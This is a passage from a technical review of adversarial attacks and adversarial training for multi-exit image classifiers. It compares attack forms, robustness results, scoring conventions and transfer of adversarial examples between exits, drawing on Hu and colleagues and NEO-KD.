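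Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, attack several separate networks in this way by adjusting the weights during the attack. Written for $N$ exits, their objective is

$$\max_{x' \in B} \; \min_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i(x') + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w_i - \frac{1}{N}\Big)^2$$

Without the second term, the inner minimisation would put all the weight on the exit with the smallest loss, and the attack could switch exits at every step. The second term pulls the weights towards equality, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly. A very large $\gamma$ gives the average attack, while a $\gamma$ near zero gives the pure attack on the smallest loss. The algorithm alternates between one PGD step on the image, with the weights fixed, and one step on the weights, with the image fixed. The second step shifts weight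 towards the losses that are still low. It needs hardly any computation, so on a multi-exit network the whole attack would take about as much computation as the average attack. Wang and colleagues call their method APGD, but it is unrelated to Auto-PGD.

They tested it on four MNIST classifiers with an l-infinity bound of 0.2. The attack fooled all four at once on 48.17% of images with equal weights and on 90.16% with adjustable weights. With equal weights, two of the classifiers kept accuracies of 41.10% and 35.03%, while the other two were almost at zero. Adjusting the weights reduced the first two to 7.39% and 5.81% and raised the other two by less than 1.5 percentage points each. The four classifiers were separate networks with no shared layers, so the gain on a multi-exit network could be quite different.

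If no allowed image fools every exit, raising the smallest loss may spread the increase so evenly across exits that the attack fools none. In the original example, with exits that fail when their loss rises by 0.3, this attack raises both losses by 0.2 and fools neither exit, while a single attack fools one.

Perdomo and Singer choose among several images at random. An attacker who picks between the two single attacks with equal probability makes each exit wrong half the time, whereas any one fixed image leaves at least one exit always right. They define the optimal attack on a set of classifiers as the random mixture of changes to the image that makes the lowest of the classifiers' error rates as high as possible. To find it, they start with equal weights on the classifiers, look for the change that does the most damage to the weighted set, reduce each classifier's weight in proportion to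 the loss that the change causes it, and repeat. The attacker then picks one of the changes found, each with equal probability.

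## How the attack forms perform against trained networks

Hu and colleagues trained the same networks in several ways and ran every attack form against each trained version. They added side exits to three ordinary image networks. They added two to SmallCNN, a seven-layer network for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they added six to ResNet-38 and two to MobileNetV2, a compact network for devices with little computing power. Counting the original output, the networks have three, seven and three exits, respectively.

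### The exit rule, the attacks and the training methods

As in BranchyNet, an image leaves once the entropy of the prediction is below the exit's threshold. (An appendix to the paper reverses the inequality.) On ResNet-38, the thresholds rise from 0.32 at exit 1 to 1.35 at exit 6, so leaving early requires a much more confident prediction than leaving late. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, a top probability of 0.95 gives an entropy of 0.31, just low enough to leave at exit 1, while a top probability of 0.68 is enough at exit 6.

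All the attacks use PGD. On MNIST, the bound is 0.3, the step size is 0.01, and both training and testing use 40 steps. On CIFAR-10, the bound is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255, with 10 steps in training and 20 in testing.

In adversarial training, Hu and colleagues add up each exit's loss on the original image and on one altered image, which is the same for every exit. They weight the exits equally in SmallCNN and give later exits more weight in the two CIFAR-10 networks. They train three versions of each network this way, making the altered images with a single attack on the last exit, an average attack or a max-average attack. They train a fourth version normally, without altered images.

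The table below shows the seven-exit ResNet-38's accuracy, in percent, under nine attacks: one single attack per exit, the average attack and the max-average attack. Each column is a training method.

| Attack | Normal | Last exit | Average | Max-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43 | 83.74 | 82.42 | 83.79 |
| Single, exit 1 | 0.12 | 12.02 | 71.56 | 69.71 |
| Single, exit 2 | 0.01 | 5.58 | 66.67 | 63.11 |
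| Single, exit 3 | 0.04 | 42.73 | 60.65 | 60.72 |
| Single, exit 4 | 0.06 | 34.95 | 50.17 | 47.82 |
| Single, exit 5 | 0.06 | 41.77 | 44.83 | 45.53 |
| Single, exit 6 | 0.11 | 41.68 | 45.83 | 44.12 |
| Single, exit 7 | 0.13 | 42.74 | 47.52 | 49.82 |
| Average | 0.01 | 9.14 | 42.09 | 43.32 |
| Max-average | 0.01 | 7.15 | 40.53 | 43.43 |

Each figure is the accuracy of the whole network under its exit rule. The 5.58% in the second column is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly, at whichever exit produces the output, when the attacker has raised the loss at exit 2. It is not the accuracy of exit 2 itself.

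### Training against the last exit only

The network trained against attacks on its last exit has an accuracy of 42.74% when the attacker also targets that exit, slightly above the 42.29% of an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-38 with one output. Targeting exit 2 instead reduces the multi-exit network's accuracy to 5.58%.

The exit rule makes this weakness worse. Once exit 2 is confidently wrong, the network never runs the better-protected layers above it. An attack on exit 7 affects the answer only if the image gets past the six earlier exits or happens to fool one of them.

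The other two networks show the same weakness at exit 1. After training against the last exit, SmallCNN kept 96.70% accuracy when the attacker targeted that exit but 60.50% when the target was exit 1. For MobileNetV2, the figures were 46.69% and 37.40%. In both networks, the exit just before the last one was well protected. On ResNet-38, however, exit 3 held up better than exit 4, so protection doesn't fall steadily with distance from the last exit.

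On this ResNet-38, the single attack on exit 2 was stronger than the two attacks that take every exit into account. It left lower accuracy than either the average attack (9.14%) or the max-average attack (7.15%). An attacker who knows that exit 2 is weak therefore gains nothing by also attacking the other six exits.

Hu and colleagues also tried training against single side exits. They report only that the results were much worse than with the last exit.

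### Average and max-average training

After training with either combined form, the early exits are no longer weak. The single attacks on exits 1 and 2 become the least harmful of the nine, and the combined attacks become the most harmful. Hu and colleagues summarise each network by its worst-case accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. The table compares this figure, in percent, with the accuracy of the single-output network under PGD.

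| Network | Single output | Average training | Max-average training | Computation saved by max-average-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallCNN, MNIST | 96.31 | 96.30 | 96.43 | 34.30 |
| ResNet-38, CIFAR-10 | 42.29 | 40.53 | 43.32 | 27.20 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 46.92 | 45.93 | 46.99 | 29.99 |

After average training, all three multi-exit networks do slightly worse than the single-output network. After max-average training, all three do slightly better, by small margins of 12, 103 and 7 images out of 10,000. At an accuracy near 43%, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about half a percentage point, and a second training run could move the result further. Under FGSM, the advantage on ResNet-38 disappears, with a lowest accuracy of 51.05% for the max-average-trained network and 51.11% for the single-output network. The results therefore support roughly equal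 robustness with less computation, a weaker claim than the "stronger robustness" in the paper's conclusion.

Even against the average attack, the ResNet-38 trained on average examples did worse than the one trained on max-average examples, with 42.09% compared with 43.32%. Hu and colleagues suspect that averaging the losses smooths away useful gradients. *NEO-KD* reports a much larger difference on a seven-exit network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With the paper's own training method, mean accuracy over the exits under the average attack was 22.88% after training on max-average examples and 15.63% after training on average examples. Training on max-average examples also gave higher accuracy with two other training methods in that comparison.

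The drawback is the cost: with seven equally spaced exits, making max-average examples takes about four times the work of making average ones.

### The computation saved

The paper's abstract states computational savings of over 30%. SmallCNN saves that much, and MobileNetV2 almost does. ResNet-38 with max-average training uses an average of 57.81 million multiplications per image, 27.20% fewer than the single-output network's 79.42 million. The saving is 28.35% with average training and 39.20% with training against the last exit.

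A large saving in computation can be a sign that an attack is succeeding. The normally trained ResNet-38 saves 62.96%, more than any of the defended versions, but almost every attacked image fools it. It uses 29.41 million multiplications in the PGD experiment and 65.74 million in the FGSM experiment. The network and its accuracy on unaltered images are the same in both, so these counts apparently describe attacked images. If so, the network is fast under PGD because it makes confident but wrong predictions at an early exit, and its savings on unaltered images may be different.

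Compressing a network can also save computation. Hu and colleagues compare their multi-exit ResNet-38, trained with the max-average attack, with ATMC, a method that compresses a network and trains it adversarially at the same time. ATMC reached 43.02% accuracy under attack with 56.82 million multiplications, about the same as the multi-exit network. A simpler method prunes the network first and then trains it adversarially. At about 49 million multiplications, the multi-exit network was more than two percentage points more accurate under attack than this method.

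### Whether average or max-average is the stronger attack

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, how the attack forms perform depends on the network. The next table gives accuracies in percent for the six networks with average or max-average training. The last column is the accuracy under the most harmful single attack.

| Network and training | Average attack | Max-average attack | Best single attack |
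|---|---|---|---|
| SmallCNN, average | 97.37 | 96.82 | 96.30 |
| SmallCNN, max-average | 97.42 | 96.89 | 96.43 |
| ResNet-38, average | 42.09 | 40.53 | 44.83 |
| ResNet-38, max-average | 43.32 | 43.43 | 44.12 |
| MobileNetV2, average | 45.93 | 49.33 | 49.33 |
| MobileNetV2, max-average | 47.00 | 50.18 | 46.99 |

The max-average attack is stronger than the average attack on SmallCNN and on the average-trained ResNet-38. The two are equally strong on the max-average-trained ResNet-38, and the average attack is more than three points stronger on both versions of MobileNetV2.

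In the last column, a single attack on the last exit lowers accuracy more than max-average on three of the six networks, even though max-average can choose that same attack. The clearest case is the MobileNetV2 trained with max-average, where the single attack leaves 46.99% accuracy and max-average leaves 50.18%. Max-average picks the attack with the highest mean loss, which evidently was often not the one that made the network answer wrongly.

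Max-average can also be stronger than any single attack on a fixed exit, because it can target a different exit for each image. On the average-trained ResNet-38, it leaves 40.53% accuracy, over four points lower than the best of them.

The max-average attack's extra runs matter more when each run is weak. Against the normally trained ResNet-38, single-step attacks on individual exits reduced accuracy to between 8.13% and 20.69%, and the average attack reduced it to 11.41%. Max-average, which picks from seven single-step attempts, reduced it to 2.09%. With 20 steps of PGD, all of these attacks reduced accuracy almost to zero.

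Weighting the exits at random made the attack slightly weaker than weighting them equally. The average-trained ResNet-38 had 43.11% accuracy under random weights and 42.09% under equal weights (the average attack), while the max-average-trained one had 44.86% and 43.32%.

*NEO-KD* gives a more uniform answer. The paper tests MSDNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, and SmallCNN on MNIST, using 50 steps of PGD. It reports the accuracy of each exit over all test images, as in anytime prediction, and then the mean over exits. These are the means, in percent, for networks with adversarial training on seven-step max-average examples and no further defence:

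| Dataset | Exits | $\epsilon$ | Max-average attack | Average attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 0.3 | 94.15 | 92.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 8/255 | 45.91 | 40.04 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5 | 2/255 | 31.84 | 27.61 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 2/255 | 30.45 | 25.58 |

The average attack is stronger on every dataset, although it uses only one run and max-average uses three or five. The networks' training on max-average examples probably doesn't explain this, because on CIFAR-100 the average attack was also stronger against networks trained on average examples. With the paper's own training method, the average attack left 15.63% accuracy and max-average left 21.60%.

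Differences in scoring probably explain part of the disagreement. The average attack tries to lower something close to the mean accuracy over exits. A max-average example targets one exit, so the other exits keep the mean up. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, only the exit used for each image counts, so the other exits don't affect the score. Scoring can't explain all of the disagreement, because the average attack was also stronger on MobileNetV2, which Hu and colleagues scored with its exit rule. Xu and colleagues, who also used an exit rule or a fixed choice of exit, found max-average stronger on some architectures and the average attack stronger on others, so an evaluation should run both.

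### The pressure on later exits

The raw accuracies in *NEO-KD* only partly support its explanation that both combined attacks concentrate on later exits. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the max-average attack falls from 28.04% at exit 1 to 24.77% at exit 7. On ImageNet, accuracy under the average attack is 18.20% at exit 1 and 28.50% at exit 5, which looks like the opposite pattern.

But early exits are less accurate to begin with, so the loss of accuracy is a better measure. On unaltered Tiny ImageNet images, exit 1 is right 43.10% of the time and exit 5 is right 50.70% of the time. Max-average lowers accuracy by 11.8 points at exit 1 and 19.1 points at exit 5. The average attack lowers it by 17.9 and 22.2 points. Both attacks reduce accuracy more at the last exit, and the gap between the two exits is larger for max-average.

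That fits the explanation, which applies most directly to max-average. If examples made for late exits have the highest total loss, max-average will select them. The average attack doesn't choose between examples, so it would favour later exits only if their gradients dominated the mean during the attack. *NEO-KD* doesn't report those gradients.

### A faster form of training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) proposed a faster version in *Towards improving fast adversarial training in multi-exit network*. Xu and colleagues say it has lower time complexity. According to *NEO-KD*, it adds a penalty that keeps the weights of each exit's classifier small.

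In *NEO-KD*'s comparison, the penalty lowered robustness. With it, the three-exit CIFAR-10 network had a mean accuracy of 35.87% under the max-average attack and 30.62% under the average attack, each about ten points lower than with adversarial training alone. The comparison appears to use the same seven-step adversarial examples for every method. If so, it tests the penalty but not the fast training that the penalty was meant to support.

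### What counts as fooling the network

An altered image may fool some exits of a multi-exit network and not others, so researchers have to decide how to count it. This problem doesn't arise when a network has only one output, because the image either fools the network or doesn't.

Suppose an attacker alters 100 images for a three-exit network. Every exit is right on 30 of them, every exit is wrong on 20, and the exits disagree on the other 50. If one wrong exit is enough for the attack to succeed, accuracy is 30%. If the attacker must fool every exit, accuracy is 80%. If only the exit that answers matters, accuracy can be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on which exits answer for the 50 images where they disagree. The mean accuracy over exits also lies in this range.

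These counts are all valid, but they measure different things. An attacker who doesn't know which exit will produce the prediction can be certain of success only by fooling all of them. The mean over exits gives the expected accuracy if every exit is equally likely to be used. For a network with a confidence rule, Hu and colleagues' count reflects what users receive, because it uses the prediction from the exit where the image leaves.

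Fooling every exit does not always fool their average. Suppose a picture shows a cat. Exit 1 gives "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.6, and exit 2 gives "cat" 0.4 and "horse" 0.6. Both exits are wrong, but the mean gives "cat" 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each, so the network answers correctly. If every exit is right, the average is right too, because the correct class has the highest probability at each exit and therefore the highest mean. *NEO-KD* averages exits when it tests budgeted prediction. In that test, the CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training alone reaches at most 41.21% accuracy under the average attack, little better than the 40.04% mean accuracy of its separate exits.

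### The worst attack on each image

Hu and colleagues' worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any single attack form produces over the whole test set. This assumes that the attacker uses the same form on every image. A white-box attacker has no reason to do that, because it can try every form on each image and keep the worst result, as with PGD restarts. The answer that the exit rule produces determines which result is worst.

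A test set of four images shows how far apart the two measures can be:

| Image | Single, exit 1 | Single, exit 2 | Average | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| B | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| D | right | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 75%, so the lowest accuracy across the attacks is also 75%. But only one of the four images, D, survives all of them.

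In general, let $c_{a,k}$ be 1 if the network is right on image $k$ under attack $a$, and 0 if it is wrong. For $n$ images,

$$\min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} c_{a,k} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \min_a c_{a,k}$$

The left side is Hu and colleagues' worst-case accuracy, and the right side is the accuracy when the worst attack is chosen separately for each image. The two are equal only if one attack succeeds on every image where any of the attacks succeeds. AutoAttack already uses the second measure for networks with one output.

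Hu and colleagues do not report the right-hand side, but their results show that there can be a gap between the two sides. On the average-trained ResNet-38, accuracy is 44.83% under the strongest fixed single attack and 40.53% under max-average. Max-average uses one of the seven single-attack examples for each image, so if an attacker kept the most harmful of the seven for each image, accuracy would be 40.53% or less, assuming the same random starts. It would probably be less, because max-average doesn't always pick the most harmful example.

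This affects the comparison with the single-output network, which the max-average-trained ResNet-38 leads by 103 images out of 10,000. The average attack, the strongest of the nine against the ResNet-38, leaves 4,332 images correctly classified. If the other eight attacks together fooled 104 of those, the multi-exit network would fall behind. But a fair comparison would also run PGD nine times from different starts on the single-output network and keep the worst result for each image, which would lower its accuracy somewhat too. The published figures don't show which network would be ahead.

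### An AutoAttack result weaker than PGD

The way of counting may also explain an odd result in *NEO-KD*. The paper runs the average attack on the seven-exit CIFAR-100 network with three different algorithms. For the network with adversarial training alone, the accuracies in percent are:

| Exit | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.82 | 35.31 | 31.32 |
| 2 | 17.24 | 35.72 | 34.24 |
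| 3 | 19.03 | 36.47 | 37.27 |
| 4 | 19.41 | 36.85 | 39.67 |
| 5 | 18.97 | 37.20 | 41.20 |
| 6 | 17.90 | 37.19 | 41.73 |
| 7 | 16.96 | 36.68 | 40.45 |
| Mean | 18.05 | 36.49 | 37.98 |

On networks with one output, AutoAttack is normally at least as strong as PGD. Here it leaves more than twice as many correct answers. (The paper gives the same comparison for its own training method, but the Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack results there are identical at every exit, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

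AutoAttack starts with Auto-PGD, which here raises the mean cross-entropy loss of all exits, as PGD does. That step alone should reduce accuracy to roughly 18%. Adding three more attacks can't weaken the result unless the program discards adversarial images that fool the network.

Differences in the settings are too small to explain the gap. The adapted attacks use a bound of 0.03, while PGD uses 8/255, or about 0.0314. Even if accuracy fell linearly from 100% to 18.05% as the bound grew, the smaller bound would explain less than four points. The adapted attacks also take 50 steps where PGD takes 100, but for the paper's own training method, accuracy under PGD was 22.88% after 50 steps and 22.82% after 100.

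It is also unclear whether all three columns describe the same network. According to an appendix, the networks in this test were trained on average examples. But for the paper's own method, the PGD-100 result of 22.82% matches the network trained on max-average examples, while the average-trained network had only 15.63%. A mix-up of this kind would make the gap harder to explain, because one would expect AutoAttack figures from an average-trained network to be lower than the PGD figures.

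The success rule is a more likely explanation. The adapted Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack programs count an image as adversarial only if it fools all seven exits. If they return the original image whenever an attack fails by this rule, an altered image that fools six exits adds no errors, provided every exit classifies the original correctly. The same altered image would add six errors under PGD.

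The published figures allow a rough test of whether this effect could be large enough. Under PGD-100, the seven accuracies add up to 126.33%, so an average of 1.26 exits are right on each altered image. Under the rule, the program would restore every image on which at least one exit is still right. It would have to restore at least 37.98% of the images to reach a mean accuracy of 37.98%. Spread over that many images, the correct answers under PGD would average at most 3.3 out of seven exits per image. The rule could therefore explain the whole gap if about half of the exits or fewer are still right on images where PGD fools only some of them. That seems quite plausible for exits that often disagree.

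The pattern across exits supports the same conclusion. Restored images are unaltered, so accuracy should rise with depth as it does on unaltered images. It rises by about ten points from exit 1 to exit 6 under AutoAttack, but is nearly the same at the first and last exits under PGD. The Carlini-Wagner results fit less well, since that attack uses the same rule but accuracy rises by less than two points.

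This explanation is an inference, because *NEO-KD* does not state what its programs return when an attack fails. Its own explanation is that attacks designed for one output are relatively weak when adapted to several. Xu and colleagues also found AutoAttack weaker than PGD on some multi-exit networks. They suggest that its gradient-free part does not carry over to exits the attacker did not target, but that can't be the reason here because the average attack targets every exit. To test the inference directly, one could keep the PGD images that fool all seven exits, replace the rest with their originals, and measure accuracy again. If the result were close to 38%, the success rule would be enough to explain the gap.

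Whatever the cause, the higher accuracy under the other attack is not evidence of robustness, because PGD found allowed changes that reduce the network's mean accuracy to 18.05%.

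## Transfer of adversarial examples between exits

An adversarial example made against exit $i$ of a network may also fool another exit $j$ that the attacker did not target. This transfer between exits determines how much damage the attack does when exit $j$ gives the prediction.

### Transfer within a network and between networks

Most research on transfer concerns separately trained networks, which share no weights. An attacker who can't see the target network's weights trains a substitute, makes adversarial examples on it and hopes they also fool the target. The exits of a single network share their early layers, and a white-box attacker can compute the gradient at every exit. Transfer matters to this attacker because a single altered image has to work at whichever exit produces the prediction, not because any information is missing.

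Transfer between separate networks can be high. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained groups of three small ResNets on CIFAR-10. With ADP, an existing method that trains the networks to differ in how they spread probability over the wrong classes, 60% to 70% of attacks on one network also fooled another. The paper's own method makes images that cause one network's hidden layers to respond as they would to a different picture, and trains the other networks to classify those images correctly. This reduced transfer to between 3% and 6%. The groups' robustness to white-box attacks remained low, because the method gives the networks different weaknesses without removing them.

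An attacker can also use a multi-exit network as the substitute. *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need* (Haque and Yang, 2023) found that examples made on multi-exit networks fooled separately trained single-output networks more often than the reverse. More than 70% of the PGD examples came from the first three exits, so those took little computation to make.

### What one step does to another exit

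Let $g_i$ be the gradient of exit $i$'s loss with respect to the image. An attacker who targets exit $i$ changes the image by $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. If the step is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, the loss at exit $j$ changes by

$$\Delta L_j \approx \alpha \; g_j \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$$

A pixel value raises exit $j$'s loss if its entries in the two gradients have the same sign, and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The most that any step of this size could add is $\alpha \|g_j\|_1$, where $\|g_j\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $g_j$. An attack on exit $j$ itself achieves this. The fraction that an attack on exit $i$ achieves is

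$$a_{i \to j} = \frac{g_j \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i)}{\|g_j\|_1}$$

which lies between $-1$ and $1$.

Suppose $g_1 = (3, -1, 0.5)$ and $g_2 = (2, 1, 0.2)$. The step for exit 1 has signs $(+, -, +)$ and raises the loss at exit 2 by $(2 - 1 + 0.2)\alpha = 1.2\alpha$, which is 0.38 of the $3.2\alpha$ increase from a direct attack on exit 2. The step for exit 2 has signs $(+, +, +)$ and raises the loss at exit 1 by $2.5\alpha$, which is 0.56 of the $4.5\alpha$ increase from a direct attack on exit 1. Transfer between two exits can therefore be stronger in one direction than in the other.

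Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this kind of formula for separately trained classifiers. They worked mainly with the l2 ball, where the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the same in both directions of transfer, 0.71 in this example. In their experiments, adversarial examples transferred better when the substitute's gradients were better aligned with the target's. For the same alignment, a larger target gradient also produces a larger rise in loss.

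The formula describes one small step. Over a full PGD run, the gradients change and each step adds its own term. Whether exit $j$ gives a wrong answer also depends on how close it was to a mistake before the attack.

### Why shared layers align the gradients

If two exits share a set of blocks, both gradients pass through those blocks during backpropagation. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the shared blocks' output with respect to the image, and let $u_i$ be the gradient of exit $i$'s loss with respect to that output. Then

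$$g_i = J^\top u_i, \qquad g_j = J^\top u_j$$

If the shared blocks amplify some changes to the image much more than others, those changes dominate both gradients. Suppose there are two pixel values and two shared features, and $J$ multiplies the first value by 10 and the second by 1. Let $u_i = (1, 1)$ and $u_j = (1, -1)$, which are at right angles. The image gradients are $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, with a cosine of 0.98. A step for exit $i$ raises exit $j$'s loss by 9/11, or 82%, as much as a direct attack on exit $j$ would.

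Experiments on networks with one output also suggest that early layers matter most for robustness. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, retrained different parts of image networks and found that susceptibility was associated with the layers that extract low-level features. Retraining only the higher layers was not enough to make a network robust. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), an adversarially trained network stayed robust after its last layers were replaced and retrained on unaltered images, but its robustness dropped suddenly once earlier layers were retrained too. Exits that share early layers would therefore share any vulnerability or robustness that comes from those layers.

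The layers that two exits don't share can make their gradients point in different directions. If a shared feature raises the true-class score at one exit and lowers it at the other, $u_i$ and $u_j$ have opposite signs on that feature, and amplification makes the conflict worse. A deep exit also has more layers of its own, which can transform features that an early exit uses directly.

### A transfer map for seven exits

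*NEO-KD* measured transfer in a seven-exit MSDNet adversarially trained on CIFAR-100. It used only test images that every exit classifies correctly, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so that any error must come from the attack. For each image, 50 steps of PGD with a bound of 8/255 were used to generate a single attack against each exit. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack fools each exit, averaged over five random seeds and rounded to one decimal place.

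| Exit attacked | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Exit 5 | Exit 6 | Exit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.6 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 33.7 | 79.4 | 25.1 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 73.9 | 30.5 | 26.3 | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 32.4 | 73.3 | 30.4 | 24.6 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 23.4 | 26.8 | 29.5 | 75.4 | 28.3 | 28.2 |
| 6 | 19.9 | 18.4 | 19.8 | 22.5 | 27.7 | 76.8 | 41.7 |
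| 7 | 16.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 21.0 | 35.6 | 80.0 |

Adversarial examples made to fool exit 1 do so 81.55% of the time, but they fool exit 2 only 29.40% of the time and exit 7 only 12.89% of the time. These rates count every attacked image, including those where the attack failed at exit 1, so between 13% and 36% of the examples that fool exit 1 also fool exit 2.

Adversarial examples transfer less often between exits that are farther apart. On average, an attack on one exit also fools an exit one place away 31.3% of the time, two places away 25.0%, three places away 21.1% and six places away 14.6%. The highest rate for any pair is 41.66%, from exit 6 to exit 7, which share six blocks.

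Transfer between exits is not symmetric. An attack on exit 4 fools exit 1 on 27.30% of images, while an attack on exit 1 fools exit 4 on only 17.77%. For every pair that includes exit 1 or exit 2, the attack on the deeper exit transfers better. This might be because an attack on a deep exit has to work through the layers that an early exit uses. But that can't be the whole explanation, because among exits 3 to 7 the attack on the shallower exit transfers better in eight of the ten pairs.

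Examples made for exit 4 fool an average of 2.4 of the seven exits, counting the target, compared with 1.9 for exit 1 and 2.0 for exit 7. The middle exits are therefore the best single targets for an attacker who wants to fool as many exits as possible. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that examples made for later exits have the highest total loss, although a higher loss need not mean more errors.

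Using only images that all seven exits classify correctly probably makes transfer look weaker than it is in general. These images are likely to be easy ones, further from a mistake at each exit than images that only some exits classify correctly.

### Neighbour distillation and orthogonal labels

*NEO-KD* defends with knowledge distillation, which trains a network to match a set of probabilities (a soft label) instead of only the correct class. A common version for multi-exit networks, self-distillation, trains every earlier exit to match the last exit. According to the paper, this makes the exits more alike and so increases transfer between them. *NEO-KD* adds two terms to adversarial training, each of which gives every exit a different soft label.

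The first term, neighbour distillation, trains exit $i$ on an altered image to match the average of the probabilities that exits $i-1$, $i$ and $i+1$ give for the unaltered image. The first and last exits have only one neighbour, so they use the average of two exits. The average is a better teacher than one exit alone, and each exit gets a slightly different teacher.

The second term uses orthogonal soft labels. Each exit learns from its own probabilities on the unaltered image, but keeps only the true class and a few wrong classes that no other exit keeps. The paper's example has three exits and four classes, with class 1 as the true class. Exit 1 keeps classes 1 and 2, exit 2 keeps classes 1 and 3, and exit 3 keeps classes 1 and 4. Suppose every exit gives the unaltered image probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. After rescaling to a sum of one, the soft labels are:

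| Exit | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

All three labels share class 1, so they are orthogonal only in their wrong classes. With 100 classes and seven exits, each exit keeps 14 wrong classes. The trainer draws a new random allocation every epoch so that no exit becomes biased towards particular classes.

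Let $p_i(x)$ be exit $i$'s probabilities for an image $x$, $t_i$ the average from its neighbourhood and $o_i$ its orthogonal label. With $H(q, p) = -\sum_c q_c \log p_c$, the full loss for an image $x$ and its altered version $x'$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L_i(x) + L_i(x') + \gamma_i \big( 3\,H(t_i, p_i(x')) + H(o_i, p_i(x')) \big) \Big]$$

On CIFAR-100, $\gamma_i$ is 1 for the first three exits and 1.5 for the other four.

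Orthogonal labels may not reduce transfer much. The map counts an exit as fooled whichever wrong class it predicts, so one image can fool two exits that predict different wrong classes. The allocation is also redrawn every epoch, so no exit has a lasting set of wrong classes of its own. ADP, which relies on a similar idea, left transfer between separate networks at 60% to 70%.

### Less transfer or more robustness

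*NEO-KD* summarises each map by the mean attack success rate at exits other than the target. The mean is 23.68% with adversarial training alone, 33.36% with self-distillation and 20.12% with the full method, which the paper presents as a reduction in transfer.

But the attacks also became less successful at their own targets. If every exit is harder to fool, an attack will fool fewer exits of every kind, even if the exits are as closely linked as before. Dividing the mean success at other exits by the mean success at the target gives a rough correction. The paper does not report this ratio, but it can be calculated from the four maps:

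| Training | Success at other exits | Success at target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 23.68% | 77.21% | 0.31 |
| With self-distillation | 33.36% | 74.59% | 0.45 |
| With neighbour distillation | 22.76% | 65.07% | 0.35 |
| With neighbour distillation and orthogonal labels | 20.12% | 60.79% | 0.33 |

The full method cuts attack success by 21% at the target exit and by 15% at other exits, so the ratio of success at other exits to success at the target rises by 0.02. Between exits 1 and 2, transfer rises even in absolute terms, from 29.40% to 31.06% in one direction and from 33.73% to 35.34% in the other. The fall in mean transfer therefore seems to reflect greater robustness at every exit more than weaker links between exits. The ratio is a crude measure, though, and its rise is too small to show that the links became stronger.

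The evidence against self-distillation is much stronger. Self-distillation raises attack success at other exits by two fifths and slightly lowers it at the target exit, so transfer is higher by either measure. The full method reduces transfer compared with self-distillation, but not below the level of adversarial training without distillation.

The paper also tested each component separately on a three-exit CIFAR-10 network under the average attack. Mean accuracy was 40.04% with adversarial training alone. Adding only the orthogonal labels, which are meant to reduce transfer, lowered it to 39.01%. Adding only neighbour distillation raised it to 40.97%, and adding both raised it to 44.20%. These accuracies don't show that the gain from combining them comes from reduced transfer.

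### "Limited" and "strong" transfer

*NEO-KD* attributes the vulnerability of multi-exit networks to "strong" transfer between exits, whereas Hu and colleagues describe this transfer as "limited". They use this to explain why adversarial training on examples that target the last exit left their ResNet-38 vulnerable.

Their results support that description for that network, where attacking exit 2 did far more damage than attacking the last exit. If examples made for the last exit had also reliably fooled the early exits, many more images would have exited early with a wrong answer.

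The training helps to explain this. Every exit was trained on altered images made for the last exit, so the early exits learned to resist only those images. When the same network was trained normally, an attack on the last exit reduced the network's accuracy to almost zero. The examples must have either fooled the earlier exits or left their confidence too low to give an answer.

The accuracy of the whole network doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities. If an exit loses confidence and passes the image on, the attack has not fooled that exit but may still succeed at a later one. *NEO-KD* avoids this problem in its map by testing every exit on every image, regardless of which exit would have produced the network's output.

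By that more direct measure, it is hard to justify calling the transfer "strong". A single attack fools another exit about a quarter of the time, compared with 60% to 70% between Yang and colleagues' separate networks. The comparison isn't fair, because those networks had no adversarial training and classified ten classes instead of 100, but it does show that shared layers alone don't guarantee unusually high transfer. Neither *NEO-KD* nor Hu and colleagues report how often random changes of the same size fool each exit, so some of the apparent transfer may come from images that an exit would misclassify after almost any change.

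Adversarial training can strengthen transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that targeted examples transferred far better between separate networks when the source network had been adversarially trained with a small perturbation bound. The effect could be different in a multi-exit network, where the source and target exits are trained together.

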